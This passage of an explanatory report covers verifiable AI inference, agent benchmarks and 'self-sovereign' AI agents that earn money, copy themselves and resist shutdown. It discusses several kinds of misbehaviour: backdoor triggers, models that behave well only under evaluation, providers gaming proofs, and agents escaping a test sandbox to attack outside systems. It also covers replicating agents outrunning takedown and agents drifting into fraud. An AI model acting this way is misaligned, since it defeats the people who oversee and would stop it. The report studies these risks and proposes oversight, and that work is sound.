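Re-execution is closest to RDI's original argument because it spreads trust over several parties. A proof requires less trust, since it holds even if every operator is dishonest. Unlike protected hardware, however, a proof does not keep a user's prompt private from the company.

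Protected hardware also has limits. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the guarantee for Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip, excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Miller also describes a 2026 campaign to plant fake secrets in prompts and watch for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes prompts to many AI providers, disconnected three of them, apparently including one that runs only on protected hardware. This does not prove that anyone broke the chips, because secrets can also leak before reaching a chip.

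### What proving costs

In 2025, zkGPT took 21.8 seconds to prove one inference of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. That year Dawn Song co-wrote zkPyTorch, a tool that translates ordinary AI programs into a form suitable for proofs. According to noze, zkPyTorch needed 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

The best results of 2026 far exceed these. Solberg's Sable proves a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. The AI company Anthropic developed FlashProve with academic cryptographers and introduced it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Solberg reports that FlashProve handles a 401-billion-parameter model at about 111 tokens per second on one H100.

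| System | Model | Proving time | Time per token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2, 0.12 billion parameters | 21.8 s | about 0.7 s | yes |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 0.023 s | no |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, 16 billion in use per token | about 220 s for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 0.009 s | yes |

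FlashProve is about 75 times faster per token than zkGPT, even though its model uses about 130 times as many parameters per token. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since zkGPT ran on an ordinary server processor. Also in 2026, the company Attestable reported 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model. As of mid-August, it had not said which proof system it used, so outsiders could not examine the system's security.

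The two leading systems, FlashProve and Sable, differ in how much they prove. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token, the model's top choice after a given text. FlashProve also has an optional check for whole replies, but a reply that the provider has cut short still passes. Sable's proofs cover every token of a reply, the random choices among likely words, and the rule for stopping. But each proof reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would expose a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

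Both systems also replace the original model with a version that computes in whole numbers. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and FlashProve's does so at 91% to 93%. A company that serves the original may therefore be unable to produce a proof for an honest reply. Liang Song proposes checking random samples of the original computation instead, with an allowance for rounding. This gives a looser guarantee, because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass.

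In a November 2026 assessment of the resources proofs require, Xia and colleagues explain why proving remains slow. AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on larger numbers. A proof must also account for every intermediate value. Proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time. Which operation takes longest also depends on the proof system and the length of the text, so speeding up one operation may achieve little. When the researchers made four engineering changes to an older system, zkLLM, its proving time fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

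In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated how ready such tools were for governing AI. It rated proofs of inference "Requires R&D", meaning roughly five to ten years away, and protected hardware "Near-term", or two to three years. FlashProve appeared less than two months later and has made part of this assessment, which rested on demonstrations with small models, out of date. The objection about cost still holds if a company has to prove every reply. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model.

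Auditors can request proofs for a random sample of replies instead of all of them. If proving a reply costs 95 times as much as generating it, proving one in a thousand adds less than 10% to the total cost. If a company swaps models in 1% of its replies, proofs of 300 randomly chosen replies have a 95% chance of catching at least one swap. The company would have to commit to all its replies before learning which ones the auditor had picked. Proofs could therefore be useful for audits well before Ansari's five to ten years are up.

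Training is much harder to prove. In published figures that Xia and colleagues collected, proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning took 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by proving only that a finished model reaches a claimed level of performance on text the auditor chooses. With 512 tokens, this took 15.7 seconds for a model of 0.125 billion parameters and 130.6 seconds for one of 13 billion. The proof is evidence of what the model can do, but it does not show how the company trained it.

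### Code that comes with a proof

Dawn Song proposed in 2025 that AI should write software together with a proof of its security. This proof would come from formal verification, which shows that a program meets a written specification on every run, whereas a proof of inference concerns a single run. In Song's scheme, an AI system would produce the code, the specification and the proof, and a small, trusted program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote it.

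Formal verification has been rare mainly because experts take so long to write the proofs. In 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had taken 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in full. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that such AI-written proofs were now robust enough for others to build on. AI systems have also begun to prove that pieces of working cryptographic software are correct.

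Better provers do not ensure that the specification is right. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list provably satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, and mathematicians have long agreed on what it means. A web browser cannot be specified so briefly, and "this model is harmless" is even harder to specify. Song's proposal is therefore strongest for parts of a system whose job people can state exactly, such as encryption or access control. It could make the software around an AI model much safer without establishing anything about the model's goals.

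According to Solberg, FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the protocol is secure, but they only tested the programs that implement it. An error in the program that checks FlashProve's proofs could still let a false one through.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can show that a particular model produced a reply or earned a test score, but not that the test was good, the data was true or the model is safe. If someone has trained a model to respond harmfully to a rare phrase, a proof that the model produced the harmful reply can still be valid.

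Even a valid proof that a large model ran can mislead. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider keeps the advertised design and number of parameters but chooses weights that reduce the real work to that of a much smaller model, and the proof still passes. A sensible defense is to tie the fingerprint to a capability test that the provider's model must also pass.

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) argue in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* for using proofs as evidence of compliance. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to demonstrate compliance, but opening a model to inspection can expose trade secrets and personal data. With a proof, an auditor can verify a fact about the model without that exposure, then judge whether the fact satisfies the law. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on request, where the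 computation they require is easiest to justify. For a constant stream of replies, they point to methods that need less computation, such as proving a sample.

They compare the danger to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars' software reduced emissions during official tests. The comparison also shows a weakness in the case for proofs. Volkswagen's cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, and that software detected when it was being tested. A proof that the tested and deployed programs were the same would have been correct, but it would not have revealed the cheating. An AI model that behaves well only when it detects an evaluation would pass the same check.

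Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with AI pacing requirements, which limit how fast developers advance. Rival companies or governments that will not show each other their weights need such evidence, and it would be hard to agree on rules that nobody can check. But a proof covers only the computation that someone chooses to prove. It can't rule out an undeclared model running elsewhere, so inspectors would still have to account for the chips. Ansari found that none of the 20 mechanisms in *Beyond Training*, including proofs, was adequate against a highly capable state that wants to evade them.

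*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) covers these tools in a wider survey of what AI can do for blockchains and what cryptography, protected hardware and blockchains can do for AI. Giulia Fanti of Carnegie Mellon and Ari Juels of Cornell Tech edited it. Most of its authors belong to the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, a research group, and several work for blockchain companies. One of them, Pramod Viswanath, presented OML at RDI's 2024 summit.

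In their survey, Allen and colleagues find that AI and blockchain technology are still at a very early stage of meaningful integration, and that decentralized AI projects have mostly shown that training is feasible, without rigorously comparing its cost with that of centralized training. They also address misconceptions in the industry. For example, people in blockchain circles often call any short proof "zero-knowledge", although a short proof need not hide anything. They also say that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralized in name only.

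Allen and colleagues base their case for using these tools in AI on the need for system-level defenses. Most safety work consists of training models to refuse harmful requests or filtering their inputs and outputs. Allen and colleagues expect this to prove inadequate as AI agents gain autonomy and access to infrastructure, and they want the surrounding system to check which program is running and where its data came from. For instance, a payment system could reject any instruction that lacks a valid certificate, however persuasive the agent's message. This check would stop an impostor, but not an approved agent that has misread an invoice or relied on false data from a genuine source, because a certificate of origin does not guarantee that the data is correct.

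## Open agent ecosystems and self-sovereign agents, 2025–2026

In 2025 RDI's public work moved toward AI agents, AI systems that use tools and act on their own to carry out multi-step tasks. Its online courses on agents have reached more than 40,000 learners, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Summit*. The first Agentic AI Summit, in 2025, drew more than 2,000 people to Berkeley and 40,000 online. The second, on August 1 and 2, 2026, drew about 5,000 in person and 100,000 online, according to Berkeley RDI's newsletter, *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). Berkeley RDI lists over 62,000 subscribers for the newsletter.

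RDI says little about decentralization in what it published on the 2026 program. The event's description uses the word "decentralized" only in the names of its hosts, RDI and the Responsible Decentralized Intelligence Foundation. IBM Research's *IBM at Agentic AI Summit 2026* lists foundation models, agent software, evaluation, infrastructure, applications, safety and security. Decentralization is not among the five themes in RDI's recap. The closest is the fifth, that no single organization, technology or breakthrough will define the field.

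Sadki's *You cannot send an AI agent to jail* recounts that some guests discussed subjects closer to the center's older concerns. Alex Obadiah of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British research funder, described a £50 million program to build agent coordination as a public good. Two agents could meet on secure hardware, exchange information, and commit to deleting it if they reached no deal. Jennifer Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's computing college, called for more open-weight models.

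Song attended after announcing in late June that she was joining Meta's Superintelligence Labs as vice-president of AI research, to help shape the company's work on safety and security. Chow (2026), in *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*, reports that "many members" of the team at Virtue AI, an AI safety startup Song co-founded, went with her. Chow still described Song as a co-director of RDI, and RDI's August newsletter gave both titles. The remarks Chow reports concern safety, security and the economic value of agents, and do not address decentralization.

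### Open tests for agents

RDI ran a competition, AgentX–AgentBeats, alongside its course on agents. Berkeley RDI's *AgentX* gives the aim as producing realistic, reproducible tests of agents as shared public goods. It worked as follows:

1. In the first phase, teams built new tests or improved existing ones. The organizers call a test a "green agent".
2. The organizers selected some of the best green agents.
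3. In the second phase, teams built "purple agents", the systems under test, and ran them on the selected green agents. This phase had four rounds, with categories such as coding, cybersecurity and agent safety.
4. The results went on public leaderboards, and judges picked the winners.

For the last round, in May 2026, each team had to run its purple agent on at least five green agents from three categories. Berkeley RDI said judges also considered cost and technical quality.

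Outsiders can rerun an open benchmark to check a score, and new teams can use it to compare their agents with earlier ones. But a developer who knows the questions can tune an agent to them without making it better at anything else, so RDI asked for agents that could handle different tasks without "benchmark-specific hardcoding". The competition was open but not decentralized, because the tests came from many teams but RDI chose among them and set the rules.

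### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark from June 2026, keeps most of its tasks secret to guard against gaming. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), a Berkeley-led team that includes Song, collected 1,490 tasks from 55 industries, and the total has since passed 1,500. Experts submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. Engineers turned each project into a task with input files, the software it needs and a hidden reference answer, and other experts checked the result. The team published only about 150 tasks and plans to replace them periodically with private ones. Berkeley RDI wants to reach 5,000 tasks by the end of 2026.

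Scripts do most of the grading, and they often check a basic requirement before measuring quality. For instance, an agent may have to write instructions for a machine that cuts metal. If the cutting tool would collide with something, the agent scores zero. Otherwise the script measures how closely the finished surface would match the reference. Some outputs, such as video clips, need an AI judge, which answers narrow yes-or-no questions that a program then combines into a score.

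The table shows the share of public tasks on which an agent earned full marks. The later figures come from the *Agents' Last Exam* page of Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark.

| Tasks | Best result in the June paper | Claude Opus 5.5, later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (67 tasks) | 38.1% | 53.7% |
| Full-Spectrum (55 tasks, covering every industry) | 23.6% | 32.7% |
| Last-Exam (38 tasks, the hardest) | 2.6% | 15.8% |
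| All 152 distinct tasks | 24.0% | 38.2% |

A revised version has 122 public tasks. Its latest leaders are GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Qwen 4 at 46.7%. Better agents don't account for all of the rise in scores since June, because the new tasks seem to be somewhat easier. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports that Opus 5.5 scored 43.4% on the revised version, five points more than on the original.

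Secret tasks make the scores harder to game, but outsiders then have to trust the organizers to keep them secret and grade fairly. RDI's own work therefore relies on a trusted central party again. The benchmark also ranks Meta's models, and Song now works for Meta. Still, scripted grading leaves less room for favoritism than human judges would, and anyone can inspect the public tasks.

Sun and colleagues argue that a field tends to progress faster once it has a widely used, verifiable benchmark, and they hope for that effect here. Faster progress brings both benefits and risks for safety. At the summit, Song reported that agents under evaluation on a cybersecurity benchmark had escaped their isolated environment and attacked outside systems, so anyone running such a test now has to secure it as well.

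### An agent that pays its own way

In April 2026 Song co-wrote an analysis of where more capable agents could lead. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains the resources for its own operation and needs no continuing human participation. It has four properties:

- Operational independence: it works without real-time human oversight.
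- Resource autonomy: it earns and spends enough to keep running without a sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move or copy itself, which makes it hard for any single party to shut down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its behavior, strategies or tools when its surroundings change.

This is close to the opposite of Song's hope in 2022 that individual users would control their agents. The analysis assumes that agents are not conscious and covers only those that keep the main goal their developer gave them, such as earning money, so the danger it describes does not depend on an agent inventing its own goals.

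Qu and colleagues divide the path to self-sovereignty into four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | carry out long tasks with resources that a person supplies | the sponsor ends the program or withdraws access |
| 2. Self-funding | earn enough to cover its costs | the host closes the machine or account it depends on |
| 3. Replicating | start new copies and carry on from them | others remove copies faster than it makes them, or conditions change too much for it |
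| 4. Fully self-sovereign | also revise its own tools and strategies | no single party |

An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue over some period, E[R], at least covers its costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R]\ge C_{\text{model}}+C_{\text{tools}}+C_{\text{computers}}+C_{\text{fees}}+C_{\text{failures}}.$$

The costs are model usage, outside tools, rented computers, payment fees and failed attempts. Suppose an agent attempts 100 jobs in a week, completes 25 at $20 each and spends $400. It makes a $100 profit, but it has also failed 75 customers, which will probably reduce its revenue the following week.

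The third level depends on a race. Copies have to appear faster than anyone removes them:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}}>\lambda_{\text{takedown}}.$$

A self-sovereign agent can die out even if its copies spawn faster, on average, than they are removed. If copies multiply and disappear independently at constant rates, a line that starts with one copy dies out with probability λ_takedown/λ_spawn. When each copy produces an average of 1.2 new copies a week and is removed at a rate of 1 a week, that probability is 83%, but it falls to 16% for a line that already has ten copies. Early action is therefore far more effective than late action. The removals may also not be independent, because if all the copies rely on one payment service or one model provider, that company can stop them together.

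### How close existing systems are

Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility. They argue that the components exist, although no fully self-sovereign agent does. Agents still make small errors that build up over long tasks, and they can lose abilities when they modify themselves. In April, there was little evidence on earnings. One agent reportedly wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. On the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects, the best result they could cite was 2.5%.

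That last figure dates from 2025, and rising scores on Agents' Last Exam show that agents have improved since. Cost has also become less of an obstacle. Qu and colleagues wanted benchmarks that measure both revenue and cost, and Agents' Last Exam now reports cost, though not revenue. On the original public tasks, GPT-6 Luna passed 38 of 152 for a total of $21, or about 55 cents per completed task. Opus 5.5 passed 58, at about $23 per completed task. But agents in the benchmark receive tasks with clear instructions, while a freelancer has to find customers and keep them. The economic barrier is lower than it was in April, but nobody has yet shown that an agent can support itself for long.

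The most relevant experiment is Spore.fun, which began in 2024 and runs language-model agents that control their own digital wallets and social media accounts. The agents issue cryptocurrency tokens to pay for their operation and create successor agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) summarizes a study of their behavior. In that study, some lines of agents survived in real markets and others went extinct. Agents exploited quirks of the platforms they used, and descendants came to behave differently from one another, partly through exposure to social media.

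Researchers have observed agents fund themselves, reproduce and diverge, at least for a time. These findings do not show that an agent can support itself through useful work, because token sales depend on demand from speculators. They also do not show whether the agents could survive a determined attempt to remove them. Qu and colleagues consider such systems limited in their ability to adapt, and fragile because most rely on a single source of income.

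### What could go wrong, and who would answer for it

The main security worry is that an agent continually adjusting its methods to earn more may turn to spam or fraud when these pay better than honest work, even if its developer never intended it to. Qu and colleagues expect alignment training to make this less likely without ruling it out. They also foresee agents hiring people to do physical tasks and freelancers, especially junior programmers, earning less.

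When such an agent does harm, its behavior may have changed so much that investigators cannot trace the harm to anyone's decision. Qu and colleagues suggest a limited legal status like a company's, so that people could sue the agent and courts could fine it, require it to carry insurance and freeze its funds. Full legal personhood could shield the agent's makers from liability, so Qu and colleagues would still hold people liable if they deploy the agent or profit from it. For prevention, they propose watching for unusual automated purchases of computing power, adding costs or delays for fully automated participants, and checking for a human in sensitive settings.

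They consider the objection that cloud companies and governments could block these agents, and reply that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". This concedes a lot, because keeping harmful agents rare would be a real achievement. Still, they are right that early malware did lasting damage while it was rare. They also expect the first self-sovereign agents to share earnings with their developers, because developers want to profit. That is somewhat encouraging, since investigators could trace the money to a person.

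### The missing off switch

Song originally argued for systems that keep working after an attacker has taken over some of the operators. A court trying to stop a harmful agent running on such a system is in the same position as that attacker. In the earlier example of five independent operators, the attacker succeeded less than 1% of the time, and a court with the same odds against each operator would do no better. Allen and colleagues also raise the danger that this resilience protects harmful agents from the authorities in their survey of AI and blockchains.

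Hu and Fangting describe how far this could go on a blockchain. A trusted execution environment can hold an agent's keys so that even the person who deployed the agent cannot extract them. An agent that runs out of money only pauses, and anyone can revive it by paying. It keeps running if its owner dies or loses their own keys, and "nobody can stop what nobody owns". They cite The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Halting it in 2016 took a disputed change to the entire network.

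Most of their paper is fiction about a technical standard from 2035 that requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir. They alternately attack and repair the standard. In the last attack, an agent acquires a fake human owner with all the paperwork in order. No repair is permanent, because each one amounts to a stricter check of who is human. The exercise provides little evidence about the future, but it identifies the weak point in any rule that requires an owner.

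Agents still depend on services outside the blockchain. Hu and Fangting point out that websites can delist an agent, issuers of some digital currencies can freeze its funds, and data suppliers can refuse to serve it. Decentralization is incomplete at these points, as it was with Covenant-72B's use of Cloudflare storage. A project that removed all these dependencies in the name of security would also remove the remaining means of stopping a harmful agent. The tools Buterin prefers, which people work with closely, avoid this problem because their users can stop using them.

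### Proposals for accountable agents

Neil Lawrence, a chief scientist and company founder, told the 2026 summit that computers "cannot be sent to jail". *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes systems outside the agent that would connect it to somebody who can be held responsible. Identity binding means verifying a person or company, then linking that identity to the agent or its actions, much as a license plate links a car to its owner. The identity need not be public, since an intermediary could hold it and release it only for a legitimate purpose such as a court case.

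Each running agent could also carry an ID, which would let investigators trace a helper agent back to the one that created it. An oversight layer would flag risky actions, let a person reject them, and record who approved what. Rollbacks would void or undo harmful actions, such as a mistaken change to employees' pay. Chan and colleagues note that oversight layers and rollbacks help the first organization that adopts them, while IDs are useful only if other parties recognize them.

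These tools have drawbacks. Identity checks can expose whistleblowers, and a certificate can mislead. One study found that websites with a well-known privacy seal were less trustworthy than those without it.

No single party can impose such tools when agents from different organizations interact. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. In the first, one organization governs every agent and can change or stop any of them. In the second, several organizations share agreed rules, and each gives up some control. In the third, an open environment, agents use public infrastructure with no central authority, and failures can spread through a whole population of agents. Organizations in this setting have to rely increasingly on public infrastructure and collective action. Self-sovereign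 agents would operate in this third setting, where Chan and colleagues' tools are hardest to enforce.

Few of the proposals need decentralization:

| Proposal | Does it need decentralization? |
|---|---|
| Oversight and rollback | No. Somebody must have the power to intervene, and a ledger that nobody can alter makes reversal harder. |
| Agent IDs | No, but organizations need a common standard. |
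| Identity binding | No, though dividing the records among several holders would protect people's names better than one database. |
| A meeting place for rival agents | Sometimes. It helps when neither side trusts the other or a central host. |

Threshold trust could also govern an agent's off switch. Suppose any three of five independent guardians can stop an agent. If each has a 10% chance of being unavailable, the guardians fail to stop a harmful agent about 0.9% of the time, compared with 10% for a single guardian. If each instead has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the risk of a malicious shutdown also falls from 10% to about 0.9%. This would give RDI's argument a direct use in safety, provided that the agent runs on machines where the guardians' stop order takes effect. A developer who wants an unstoppable agent will choose other machines, so the companies that supply computing power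 and payments would have to require this arrangement.
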